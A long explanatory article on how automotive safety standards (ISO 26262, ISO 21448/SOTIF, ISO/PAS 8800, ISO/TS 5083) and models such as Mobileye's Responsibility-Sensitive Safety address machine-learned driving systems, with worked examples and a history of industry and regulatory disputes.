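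Salay and colleagues thought the standard could be adapted. One of their proposals was to base its requirements on the purpose of each technique. The rule about variable names exists to prevent confusion that hides bugs, so the standard could require any accepted technique that makes the implementation clearer. This is sensible but assumes such techniques exist. Salay and Czarnecki admitted a year later that most good practice in machine learning had not reached consensus, and that learned components had no generally accepted design principles to replace the old ones.

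They also proposed dropping the requirement for a complete specification, but only where the software has to perceive human categories such as pedestrians. Developers would still specify what they could, including what the training data must cover. They could require that a pedestrian be under nine feet tall (eight in the later report), or that adding snow to a picture not change the network's answer. For high ASILs, they would also need some protection against the network's errors, such as a second recogniser with a different design and training data.

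Partial specifications are useful, but the height limit helps with the less dangerous error. It can stop the car from mistaking a tall signpost for a person, but it can't reveal a person the network has missed. For that, engineers need a condition that guarantees something is a pedestrian, and Salay and Czarnecki's attempt at one includes two legs, two arms, a torso and a head. A person in a wheelchair might not satisfy it. Engineers would also have to specify a leg, which is no easier than specifying a pedestrian.

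### Arguing for one network

If a learned component can't comply with the standard line by line, its developers can still try to argue that it is safe. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017), in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, sketched such a safety case for a network that detects objects in camera images. Its top claim is that the remaining risk from the network's weaknesses is acceptable. Five claims support it:

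- The training data reflect the conditions in which the car will drive.
- The network still works when those conditions change.
- It behaves consistently across critical situations, so that a tiny change in an image does not flip its answer.
- It behaves the same in the car as it did on the computers that trained it.
- It tolerates changes to the car, such as a camera at a different height.

The evidence would come from several sources, including the coverage of the training data, systematic tests, and maps of which parts of an image most influenced an answer. Checks while driving would add to it, such as whether a pedestrian detected in one video frame is still detected in the next, and whether radar confirms what the camera detects.

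In the sketch, the network might have to locate people from a distance X1, to within X2 sideways, while missing no more than a fraction X3 and raising false alarms at a rate no higher than X4. The acceptable values depend on the car's speed and braking, and on whether another sensor will catch what the camera misses, so nobody can call the network safe in isolation. Burton and his co-authors left all four values open. Two years later, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues wrote that there was still no consensus on how to demonstrate the performance of such algorithms. Burton concluded in a later blog post, *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning*, that a perfect argument will never be possible at design time, which is why developers have to keep monitoring the car in use.

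Spanfelner and colleagues had wanted the second edition of ISO 26262 to address weaknesses of this kind. It came out in 2018 and did not cover autonomous driving as such, as Automotive IQ's *What challenges does autonomous driving pose to ISO 26262 Part II?* had reported the year before. That work went into separate documents, first ISO 21448 and later ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles.

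### One network for the whole task

Salay and colleagues wanted ISO 26262 to allow machine learning only inside individual components, with ordinary programming to connect them. The alternative is end-to-end learning, in which one network takes in raw sensor data and outputs steering commands. Researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA had demonstrated this approach in 2016.

They objected that an end-to-end network has no stable parts. Engineers might find a region that seems to detect lanes, but it emerged from training, and retraining on slightly different data could rearrange the whole network. An assessor therefore could not examine the system piece by piece or rely on an examination done before retraining. They also warned that end-to-end training can in some cases need exponentially more data.

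Developers built end-to-end systems anyway. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, London-based Wayve and Canada's Waabi as builders of these systems. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla scrapped its older modular code. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, granted that modules were much easier to debug, but said that "codifying human values was really difficult". This extends the pedestrian question from recognising things to deciding what to do about them. If Salay and colleagues were willing to relax the specification for perception because nobody could write it, Elluswamy can fairly ask why driving decisions should be different.

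The poor fit with the standard has not deterred investors or car makers. Wayve has raised $2.8 billion (Claims Journal, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans*, 2026), and Mercedes-Benz plans to have Wayve's software in production cars within two years (Lambert, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*, 2026).

The argument that these systems are safe is less developed than the argument that they drive well. Elluswamy discusses what programmers can express, and Wayve argues that a single network adapts more easily to new cities, but neither point gives an assessor a way to check the network. In London, Wayve's rides with Uber still have a human in the driver's seat. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the cars' private-hire licences legally require one, and that a separate route to a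 driverless permit has not been used. Tesla put driverless Cybercabs into paid service in Austin in September 2026, but only a few, according to The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi*. A fleet that small will need a long time to produce a meaningful injury rate.

Waymo, which runs a far larger driverless service, has moved towards fewer and bigger learned models but does not rely on a single one. Waymo (2026) argues that pure end-to-end systems risk failures that nobody can explain, and it has added a separate validation layer that checks every path its driving software proposes. One of its executives told Axios that such systems had not met the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo has a commercial interest in criticising its rivals' approach, though it also says it tried the same tools.

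NVIDIA has arrived at a similar approach. At an industry summit in September 2026, it described running a conventional driving system beside its learned one, with an arbitration layer that evaluates the paths from both and chooses between them (Nikkei Business, *E2E Autonomous Driving Summit Seminar Review*, 2026).

Salay and colleagues' worry about assessing end-to-end learning has held up better than any hope they had of keeping it off the road. Waymo and NVIDIA both put a separate check around the learned driver, much as Koopman and Wagner suggested in 2016. But Waymo describes its validation layer as "AI-based", whereas Koopman and Wagner wanted a monitor simple enough to certify by conventional methods. A more capable checker can probably judge situations that a stopping-distance rule can't, such as the person at the kerb. However, to the extent that it too has learned from examples,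 its developers have to justify it without a complete specification.

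## What did SOTIF add?

A car can hurt somebody while every part of it works as designed. For example, an emergency braking system on a motorway might mistake a road sign for a vehicle and brake so hard that the driver behind cannot stop in time. ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" (ISO, 2022) and deals with faults that make a car depart from it, but in this case the car has no fault and the design itself is inadequate.

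Protection against this kind of harm is called safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). ISO (2019) published its first document on the subject, ISO/PAS 21448, as a "publicly available specification", which is less formal than a full standard. It mainly covered emergency braking and driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2. Developers could also use it for higher levels, with the caveat that those levels might need additional measures.

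The full standard, ISO 21448, followed in 2022. It covers Levels 1 to 5 and adds a clause on what developers should do once the cars are in use. Both versions exclude cyberattacks and deliberate tampering but include misuse that developers could reasonably foresee, such as a driver falling asleep while using a Level 2 system. The next edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* was a working draft in July 2026.

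### Weaknesses and what sets them off

The standard's basic concept is the functional insufficiency, a weakness in the design. The specification may omit something, such as an uncommon road sign, or the technology may have a limit, such as a sensor's range. The weakness leads to hazardous behaviour only when the car meets certain circumstances, called a triggering condition. In the motorway example, the weakness is inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle. Engineers can therefore improve the perception or keep the car away from the condition.

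ISO says that gaps in the specification need different remedies from ordinary design mistakes, though it accepts that one could read such gaps as design mistakes, which ISO 26262 already covers. The distinction seems right, because engineers can find an ordinary bug by comparing the software with its requirements, but that comparison won't reveal a missing requirement.

The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them:

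| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: preserve and enlarge | Area 2: fix the design or restrict its use |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: no action needed | Area 3: search, and estimate what remains |

Developers shrink Area 3 by discovering dangerous scenarios, which moves those scenarios into Area 2. They shrink Area 2 by changing the design or limiting where the car drives. A growing list of known problems can therefore be a good sign during testing, as long as engineers then deal with them.

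In a SOTIF analysis, engineers can start with a component's weakness and look for situations that would expose it. For example, a heavy woollen coat can interfere with ultrasonic sensors, so a parking system might miss the person wearing it. Engineers can also start with a list of road and weather conditions and ask which components would perform poorly in each. They then test the system against known dangers on a track or in simulation, and use long drives, fleet trials and randomised simulations to look for unknown ones.

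One of ISO's own examples covers the cola can problem that worried Spanfelner and colleagues in 2012. A radar-based braking system mistakes a "beverage can" for an obstacle. The developers limit how hard or how long the system can brake, so that a false alarm does less damage. They then test the known causes of false alarms and eliminate all but one, a moving can. They accept that one because they assume cans rarely roll in front of cars, but the example gives no figure for how rarely.

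### A pedestrian in low sun

ISO mentions low sun as a problem for cameras several times. Suppose a robotaxi relies mainly on a camera to detect pedestrians, and sometimes misses them when it drives towards the setting sun. (The details and numbers here are invented, but the steps are those of the standard.)

The hazard is that the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian on a crossing. Engineers rate severity and controllability much as they would under ISO 26262, but they use the ratings to decide whether the behaviour could cause harm and how much validation it needs, not to assign an ASIL. With a robotaxi, the pedestrian is the only person who might still avoid the collision.

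The developers then set an acceptance criterion, which defines how much risk is tolerable. They might decide that the car may hit a pedestrian on a crossing no more than once in 10 million kilometres, based on how often human drivers do so in the same city. ISO also requires that no particular situation lead to the hazard systematically. If the camera fails at one west-facing crossing every clear evening, the developers have to deal with it even if the fleet's overall rate is well below the limit. This requirement would also catch the school-bus defect in the earlier example.

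The engineers then find the cause. The camera can't capture very bright and very dark areas in the same image, so a person in dark clothes disappears when the sun is within 10 degrees of the centre of the image. A wet road makes the problem worse by reflecting the light. The camera's limitation is the functional insufficiency, and the combination of sun angle, clothing and road surface is the triggering condition.

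They can change the design by moving the camera, writing software that detects glare, or adding a lidar, which doesn't depend on the camera's image. They can also restrict what the car does. In ISO's example, a car whose camera is blinded by the afternoon sun carries on with reduced authority, using radar and other sensors. The robotaxi could slow down when it detects glare, or its operator could remove west-facing streets from the ODD for the hour before sunset. Another of the standard's remedies, handing control to the driver, isn't available to the robotaxi. Each change needs its own analysis, because a car that slows suddenly at every flash of sunlight might be hit from behind.

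To verify the fix, the engineers put a dummy on a test track at sunset and feed recorded glare into the software. For validation, they drive through the city on many clear evenings, looking for failures they didn't predict. Suppose they discover that a glass office tower reflects the low sun into the camera when the car is heading east. The restriction on west-facing streets doesn't prevent this. The discovery moves the scenario from Area 3 to Area 2, so the engineers have to return to the design.

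After release, the operator can keep comparing the camera with the lidar and investigate whenever only the lidar detects a person. This may reveal problems that did not exist during testing, such as a new glass building or a lens cover scratched with age.

### How can anyone measure the unknown?

Developers can't list the dangerous scenarios that remain unknown (Area 3), but they can try to estimate how often the car will encounter one. In its 2019 text, ISO asks them to reduce Area 3 as far as they can "with an acceptable level of effort" and to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The argument usually depends on a validation target, a test result that would show the car meets the acceptance criterion.

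One method in the 2019 text starts with the average distance human drivers cover between incidents and multiplies it by a safety margin. A formula essentially the same as RAND's then gives the distance the car has to drive without any unintended behaviour. If human drivers have one incident per million kilometres and the margin is 2, then 95% confidence requires about 6 million kilometres. The method gives the developer a lot of freedom. At 63% confidence, for example, the same car would need only 2 million kilometres, but a car that just missed the target would have a 37% chance of passing.

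ISO acknowledges that the distance can be too large to drive, and lets developers replace some of it with simulation and with knowledge from similar systems. A cleverer way to reduce it is to count an event that is more common than a crash. In an example about false emergency braking, the developers take three steps:

1. They use traffic statistics to work out how far cars travel, on average, between rear-end collisions.
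2. They simulate a car braking for no reason in front of another, with realistic gaps and reaction times, to see what share of false alarms would end in a collision.
3. They multiply the two numbers to get the minimum acceptable distance between false alarms.

If a rear-end collision happens every 5 million kilometres and one in ten false alarms would cause one, the system may brake falsely at most once every 500,000 kilometres. A test fleet can check that rate much sooner than the collision rate, and without anyone having to get hurt. At that rate, however, false alarms would cause as many rear-end collisions as already happen, so the formula allows for an extra safety factor. The result also depends on how well the simulation represents the driver behind.

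The test drives must resemble the driving that the car will do later, which is particularly hard to establish for unknown dangers. One of ISO's examples divides the data into 50% day, 35% night and 15% dusk, with further shares for speed and weather. A fleet could match all of these percentages and almost never drive into a low sun, because the example does not include the car's direction. ISO separately recommends collecting camera data at dawn and dusk because engineers already know that cameras have trouble then, but they cannot know which conditions to add for a danger that nobody has thought of.

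Listing more factors soon becomes unmanageable. The 2019 text also includes a sample list of factors for building scenarios, which it describes as incomplete. The list omits the sun's position, yet taking one entry from each of its eight groups already gives about 22 million combinations, many of them nonsensical.

A statistical rule by Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a rough estimate of how often a car will meet new kinds of failure. After a long random test that has revealed many kinds, the rate at which new ones will appear is approximately the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the distance driven. Ten such kinds in a million kilometres suggest that the car will meet a new one about every 100,000 kilometres. The rule can help show that testing has stopped too early, but it is less useful for showing that a car is safe because it does not estimate how severe the next failure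 will be.

Developers can also search for failures deliberately. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used one language model to invent difficult scenarios and a second to criticise them. They ran the improved scenarios in simulation and used the results to decide what to try next. In their experiments, this found more hazards than the baseline methods. Such a search helps move scenarios out of Area 3, but it can't measure what is left there. Its failure rate has no simple relation to the rate on the road because it targets difficult scenarios, and it can only find dangers that the simulator can reproduce.

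### Criticism of the standard

Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448 calls for developers to learn by experiment but is still based on the assumption that they can make the specification complete enough before they deploy the car. They also think it focuses too much on crashes and too little on harms such as blocking a fire engine.

The clause on operation partly addresses the first objection, since it requires developers to keep looking for problems after release. But by the time they discover a dangerous scenario through monitoring on a public road, the public has already been exposed to it. That exposure is easier to defend for a few cars in a small area than for a large fleet. On the second objection, the 2022 edition covers remote assistance where it could create a hazard. That could help with a stranded robotaxi, although the standard still defines a hazard by the vehicle's own behaviour.

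Another criticism is that SOTIF gives developers too much choice. In the 2019 document, only the objectives were mandatory, and a company could claim compliance by arguing that it had met them. This flexibility makes sense because the technology changes quickly and a parking assistant does not need the same tests as a robotaxi. But two companies can follow the same process, choose different targets and levels of confidence, and both conclude that their remaining risk is acceptable.

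Research has not settled how to compare such conclusions. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) covered 51 papers published between 2018 and 2023. It identified unknown scenarios as one of the main challenges and found no unified criteria for judging whether SOTIF measures work. Many of the proposed methods had limited evidence. For example, one system for detecting when a car was leaving its ODD had not been tested in real traffic, and some studies covered only one function or one kind of weather. The review included only peer-reviewed papers, so companies may have better methods that they haven't published. An outside assessor can't take those methods into account without seeing the evidence for them, which is one reason to collect it in a safety case.

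### Training data and retraining

The early SOTIF work gave little guidance on how to build a learned component. Radlak and colleagues complained in 2020 that the 2019 specification did not show how to make systems with such components safe. Its two-page annex on training recommended testing a network on separately collected data in case it had learned coincidences in its training set.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is much more extensive. It adapts both ISO 26262 and SOTIF (ISO 21448) to AI components, and also covers some that SOTIF leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. Its largest practical addition is a life cycle for datasets, in which developers analyse how faults in the data could cause harm, write requirements for the dataset, and then design, build, verify, validate and maintain it.

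A requirement for the robotaxi might specify how many pedestrians the training images must show against a low sun, in what clothing and at what distances. Glare that hides a pedestrian from the camera may also hide her from the person labelling the image, and the network will then learn that the road was empty. The engineers could use lidar recordings to find the people the labellers missed.

ISO/PAS 8800 also covers what happens after release. Developers collect data from the field, assess the risks they find, and periodically re-examine their argument that the component is safe. If they retrain the network, they have to validate and approve it again before they put it back in the cars, because a network retrained on more sunsets, for instance, might be worse at night.

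The document doesn't say how many sunset images are enough. ISO says AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for it to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Hodge and colleagues call this an open gap in method, because developers know what they have to achieve but not how to verify or measure it. ISO has already marked the document for revision.

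## Could companies define safe driving themselves?

ISO 21448 lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable and doesn't define careful driving. No other standard defined it in 2017. That year Mobileye, a driver-assistance company that Intel bought the same year, proposed a mathematical definition. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

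Like Koopman and Wagner a year earlier, they had given up on proving safety through test driving. Their target of one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion test miles to confirm, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. They didn't think simulation would solve the problem, because a simulator that predicts one version's crashes accurately can still be wrong about the next. The new version might occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator might not reproduce their reaction.

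No rule can keep a car out of every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on all sides, can't stop them from driving into it. RSS therefore has a narrower aim, which is that the car should never cause a crash. Outside researchers accepted this premise in *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018). Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors started from the legal duty to take reasonable care and turned five everyday rules into mathematics:

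- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on your right of way.
- Be careful where you can't see far.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

### A following distance with a proof

For the first rule, suppose the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to react, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that moment. The gap has to be at least

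d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the follower's speed and u is the leader's. The follower's response time is ρ, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. The follower then brakes at b or harder, while the leader brakes no harder than B. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it brakes, and the third is its stopping distance from the speed it has then reached. The last term is the leader's stopping distance, which gives the follower extra room.

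Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a response time of 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The follower covers 31 metres before braking and reaches 32 m/s. It then needs 32²/8 = 128 metres to stop, while the leader stops in 30²/16, or about 56 metres. The minimum gap is 31 + 128 − 56, or about 103 metres.

This compares only where the two cars stop, which is enough if the leader brakes harder than the follower. After the moment their speeds match, the leader is always slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

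When the gap is shorter than d, the situation counts as dangerous and the following car must make a "proper response". During the response time, it may accelerate at no more than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car may not set off while the gap is unsafe.

The proof that such a car never hits the one in front is by induction. At the start, the car is stationary and has hit nobody. Any later crash must happen during a dangerous spell, and every such spell starts from a gap that was just long enough. By the definition of d, a proper response from that moment avoids a crash, and the spell ends with a safe gap or a stopped car. The same reasoning applies to every later dangerous spell.

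Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to sideways movement, junctions and car parks. Two cars side by side are always too close lengthwise, so the danger begins when one drifts towards the other, and the proper response is to stop drifting. In heavy traffic, the car works out its response to each neighbour separately and applies the strictest limit. The definitions must keep these duties from conflicting. For example, a car has no duty to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, because it might also have to brake for the car ahead.

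### Choosing the numbers

The proof holds for any values of a, b, B and ρ as long as b is smaller than B, but the car is only safe if the values are true. Changing one number at a time in the example gives very different gaps:

| Assumption | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| Original values | 103 m |
| The follower brakes at 6 m/s² or harder, instead of 4 | 60 m |
| The follower responds in 0.5 seconds, instead of 1 | 79 m |
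| The leader brakes at 6 m/s² at most, instead of 8 | 84 m |
| The leader could stop instantly | 159 m |

Suppose the developers assume their car can brake at 6 m/s², so it keeps a 60-metre gap, but on a wet road it can brake at only 4. If the car ahead brakes at 8, their car will hit it at about 67 km/h, even though the software kept the required distance and reacted on time. The proof's reasoning was correct, but it relied on a false assumption about how hard the car could brake.

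Developers can't simply choose the most cautious values. At 30 m/s, 103 metres is a gap of 3.4 seconds, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that motorway drivers commonly leave less than 1.5 seconds. Other drivers would keep moving into the space, and the car would have to drop back each time. The researchers therefore wanted regulators to set the values, because the values determine what every driver may assume about the others.

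The same sensitivity appears in other models. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) describes a simulated car merging in front of a faster one. Adjusting the assumed limits on each car's manoeuvres to reflect who was responsible for leaving room substantially changed which positions counted as unsafe.

### Slopes, ice and sensor errors

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examined whether a real car could determine the numbers that Intel's model requires. Intel funded the study and employed Weast, so it was partly the company's review of its own model, though a tough one.

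They first found that the formula misses crashes in which the follower has the better brakes and the cars collide while both are still moving. For example, ignoring response time, a car braking at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s stops in 56 metres, and a car ahead of it braking at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s stops in 50, so the formula requires a gap of only 6 metres. But the follower gains 12.5 metres on the leader before their speeds match, so it would crash. Koopman and his co-authors added a second calculation for such cases.

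Physical conditions are harder to deal with. Braking depends on the grip between tyre and road, and gravity works against it on a downhill slope. A 10% slope takes roughly 1 m/s² off both cars' braking, which would raise the 60-metre gap in the example to about 69. A car in a bend has less grip left for braking because it uses some to turn. The follower also can't detect whether the leader has better tyres or upgraded brakes. Even on the same stretch of road, the leader might brake on a cleared strip while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice.

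They calculated the minimum gap between two cars at 25 m/s under different braking assumptions. The gap was typically about 40 metres with good brakes and good grip, but over 600 metres if the following car was on ice. A car that always left enough room for ice would be impractical on dry roads.

Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the ODD into many small ones, each with its own limits on grip, slope and speed, and proving a safe distance for each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right ODD. They admit that this might look like "shuffling uncertainty around", but it has practical advantages. Engineers can test the worst case of each small ODD on a track, and the car can switch to a cautious one before it has direct evidence of danger, such as when it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather. However, the proof would still fail if the car met a patch of ice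 without warning.

RSS also depends on the car correctly locating everyone around it. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian can obey every rule and still run her over. Mobileye proposed having at least two independent sensing systems detect each object, and argued that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate them. Fewer hours are needed because the systems' error probabilities multiply. If each system makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 30,000, both will do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This works only if their errors are independent, and heavy rain, for instance, can affect cameras and lidar together.

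Later researchers worked on these weaknesses. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites a version that allows for uncertain perception and an attempt to calibrate the numbers against recorded human driving. Even with this work, the guarantee remains conditional, but it is still useful. Engineers can measure braking and response times far more easily than a death rate. They can also use RSS to monitor a learned driver, since the rules apply however the software arrived at its plan.

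### Who is to blame?

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if it failed to make the proper response. When a compliant car is following another, the proof shows that it won't hit the car ahead, provided the assumptions hold. In other situations a compliant car can still crash, but by definition the crash is somebody else's fault. The claim that a compliant car never causes a crash covers both kinds of case.

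This lets the monitor handle the problem of the pedestrian at the kerb. Suppose she is waiting at a crossing with a red light and the approaching car has a green one. The car may drive at normal speed on the assumption that she will stay where she is. It must brake if she steps out while it still has room to stop, but it isn't responsible if she steps out too late and it hits her. On a residential street where pedestrians have priority, the car must be able to stop before it gets within about half a metre of someone standing in the road.

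Most drivers behave roughly like this, and traffic would hardly move otherwise. But a regulator counting injuries would include a child who steps out too late for a car to stop, whoever is responsible. A fleet could comply with RSS perfectly and still have a worse injury record than human drivers, if those drivers slow down near children when the rules don't require it.

Sometimes nobody in the crash is responsible. For example, a car may be following another at a safe distance when the leader swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle, and the follower hits that vehicle. The follower was entitled to assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The leader was not, but it wasn't in the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this result. They prove that no collisions would happen if everybody obeyed the rules, but that is little help on roads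 full of human drivers, who don't always obey them.

Waymo (2020) criticised mathematical models of this kind, without naming RSS. It said some focus on how a car avoids being at fault and don't fully address how it should respond when others behave unreasonably. RSS does require evasive action, but only if the manoeuvre stays within the car's duties to everyone else. Waymo also objected that nobody had agreed on the input values, and said agreement would get harder as cars moved into more complex places. Waymo was Mobileye's competitor, but Mobileye itself had said the values needed outside agreement.

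Nvidia published a rival model, the Safety Force Field, in 2019. It calculates the space each road user would pass through in an emergency stop and rules out actions that would make those spaces overlap. Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, complained publicly that Nvidia had imitated RSS.

Intel took the idea to IEEE, an engineering association that publishes standards, and led the group that wrote IEEE 2846. According to Shinde and colleagues, the 2022 standard formalises the assumptions behind safety-related driving decisions, including what other road users might reasonably do. Developers must consider, for example, how hard the car in front could brake. The standard doesn't set a single value for this, so developers could still choose either a 60-metre gap or a 103-metre one.

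### Eleven companies write a guide

Intel also worked with ten other companies on *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), which sets out how to design and test Level 3 and Level 4 systems. The others were Aptiv, Audi, Baidu, BMW, Continental, Daimler, Fiat Chrysler, HERE, Infineon and Volkswagen. MobileSyrup (2019) called the paper an extension of RSS, but its twelve principles contain no formula for safe driving.

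A third of the principles concern the person in the car. The system must make clear who is driving, check that the person is fit to take over, and reach a minimal-risk state if that person doesn't respond to a takeover request. This emphasis suited car makers planning Level 3 features for private buyers. One of the four worked examples was a motorway traffic-jam system that drove only in daylight and without rain, at up to 60 km/h. Other principles cover staying within the ODD, coping with faults, resisting cyberattacks, behaving predictably in traffic and recording data after an incident.

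The companies took the principles mainly from public authorities and consumer associations, and contributed the engineering needed to apply them. They derived 13 capabilities, such as predicting what other road users will do and noticing when the system's own performance is inadequate, then described the sensors and software that could provide them and how to test each part. They also combined functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity in one process. Waymo, which was not involved, called their work a thorough summary and a thoughtful approach.

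Their appendix on neural networks runs to more than 15 pages, while ISO's SOTIF document at the time had a two-page annex on training. The appendix divides the work into four steps: defining what the network is for, specifying its data and architecture, developing and evaluating it, and deploying and monitoring it. Radlak and colleagues found useful technical detail in it, but complained that it neither linked these steps to ISO 26262 nor said exactly which documents developers should produce, which could leave engineers unsure what to show an assessor.

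The overall goal was a positive risk balance compared with the average human driver. A German government ethics commission had recommended a positive risk balance in 2017, so the companies did not invent this test to suit themselves. But they added that a "slightly negative safety balance" in rare scenarios might be acceptable if the total was still positive. That is easier to accept for a freak event than for a recognisable defect that keeps hurting the same kind of person, such as the missed school-bus signal in the earlier example.

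The goal is also hard to verify. Wood and colleagues cite an average of 661 million kilometres between fatal crashes on German motorways. By RAND's formula, a motorway system would have to drive about 2 billion kilometres without a fatal crash to show that it was no worse than that average. Wood and colleagues instead relied on finding important scenarios and testing them, largely in simulation.

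Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, pointed out a weakness in this approach, which SOTIF shares. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of dangerous event (an invented number), each of which happens on average once in 100 million miles. After recording 100 million miles of driving, developers would still not have seen about 370 of them, and one of those 370 would happen about every 270,000 miles. The developers could fix every problem they had found and still have a car that often met dangers nobody had tested.

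The eleven companies did not bind themselves to any of this. They wrote that the publication set no minimum or maximum standard and that each company could deviate from it "in any way". Some of this freedom had a good technical reason. In *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a presentation for Continental at a workshop in Budapest that September, Lanyi and Syguda (2019) said that a complete safety case depends heavily on the product's ODD and always needs additional measures. But the disclaimer also let a company advertise its part in Audi's *Automotive and Mobility Industry Leaders Publish First-of-its-Kind Framework for Safe Automated Driving* and then ignore the contents.

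### From white paper to ISO specification

The white paper became the basis for ISO/TR 4804, a technical report that ISO published in December 2020. ISO technical reports give information but set no requirements. In April 2025 ISO replaced ISO/TR 4804 with ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) lists the main changes, including a fully revised scope, new objectives and requirements, a revised safety strategy, links to cybersecurity and more on AI safety.

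The new version gave less weight to some of the companies' choices. Positive risk balance had been the goal of the whole white paper, but ISO/TS 5083 presents a quantitative risk balance as one of several "example solutions" for deciding what risk is acceptable. It also describes how to structure a safety case and calls for developers to state their assumptions about things outside the driving system, such as instructions for emergency services and the organisation of a robotaxi service. Both would have been relevant to the blocked fire engines in San Francisco.

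The companies had done work that standards bodies had not, and ISO would probably have taken longer starting from nothing. Self-interest is easiest to suspect in what the companies left open. The white paper set no limits that could have kept a member's product off the road, and ISO/TS 5083 still leaves developers to define their own risk criteria. Mobileye is a partial exception, because it published a formula that anyone could check and asked regulators to choose the values in it. It had commercial reasons to want its model adopted, and a rule that clears a compliant car of blame appeals to carmakers. But a regulator who set the minimum braking at 4 m/s² instead of 6 would have forced Mobileye's customers to accept much longer gaps between cars.

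ISO/TS 5083 may also have little immediate effect on cars now in service, because ISO exempts any system that was already operating or under development when the specification came out. By December 2025, eight months after publication, ISO had marked the document for revision.

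## Why did software developers and automotive safety engineers clash?

Car makers and their suppliers wrote most of *Safety First for Automated Driving*, while Google and Uber came from the software industry. Software developers commonly release a product, measure what happens, and fix what goes wrong. Automotive safety engineers try to show that a product is acceptably safe before the public uses it. Each practice suits the products it developed with. A web company can usually withdraw a bad update within minutes without anyone getting hurt, but a faulty brake controller can kill someone before its maker learns of the fault.

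### Two ways of working

Real companies mix the two practices, so the columns below describe tendencies.

| | Release, measure and patch | Show safety before release |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Developers start with a rough goal and refine it as they see how people use the product. | Engineers write down hazards and requirements first, then test against them. |
| Speed of change | Small releases, as often as possible | Few releases, each with its own safety analysis |
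| Independent review | Colleagues review the code, and outsiders see the result after release. | Assessors from outside the team examine the evidence before release. |
| Who must prove what | Anyone who wants to stop a release has to show that it does harm. | The developer has to show that the risk is acceptable. |
| What counts as a bug | Misbehaviour, which matters more the more users it affects | Any route to serious harm, even a rare one, including a missing requirement |

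Practitioners who had to combine software development with safety engineering complained mostly about timing. Steghöfer, Knauss and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems*, held a focus group with two specialists from car makers and one from a medical device company. All three were helping their companies adopt agile development, in which teams work in short cycles and revise their plans often. Companies usually put the safety argument together near the end of a project, sometimes just before an audit. That fails when the software changes every few weeks, because any change can invalidate part of the argument.

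The three wanted "continuous compliance", which means being able to show at any moment that the current version meets the standard. Developers would have to maintain links between each hazard and the requirements, code and tests that address it, so that they could see what a change affected. The three knew of no method for deciding how a particular company should structure those links.

Three people are a very small sample, but other research has similar findings. *The Automotive Take on Continuous Experimentation* (2020), a study of several cases in the car industry, found that practitioners liked the idea of trying out changes on vehicles in use, but technical limits, conservative organisations and the law held them back.

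### A letter and a permit

Two disputes in late 2016 were about who had to prove what about safety. George Hotz's startup Comma.ai planned to sell a $999 device, the Comma One, that would steer certain Honda and Acura cars and control their speed. On 27 October NHTSA sent the company 15 questions, and Comma.ai faced fines of $21,000 a day if it missed the 10 November deadline. *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (Tatarevic, 2016) goes through them one by one. NHTSA asked on which roads, at what speeds and in what weather the device was safe, and what testing or analysis supported the answer. It also asked what Comma.ai had done to keep the device from interfering with the rest of the car. It urged the company to delay sales "unless and until you can ensure it is safe".

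Hotz cancelled the product the next day. He complained that NHTSA had opened with threats, and tweeted that he preferred "building amazing tech" to "dealing with regulators and lawyers", as Fortune (2016) reported. Quartz's *Self-driving car startup cancels first product* reports that he had earlier defended the device as driver assistance that did the same job as Honda's own system, but much better. Comma.ai then turned to open-source software.

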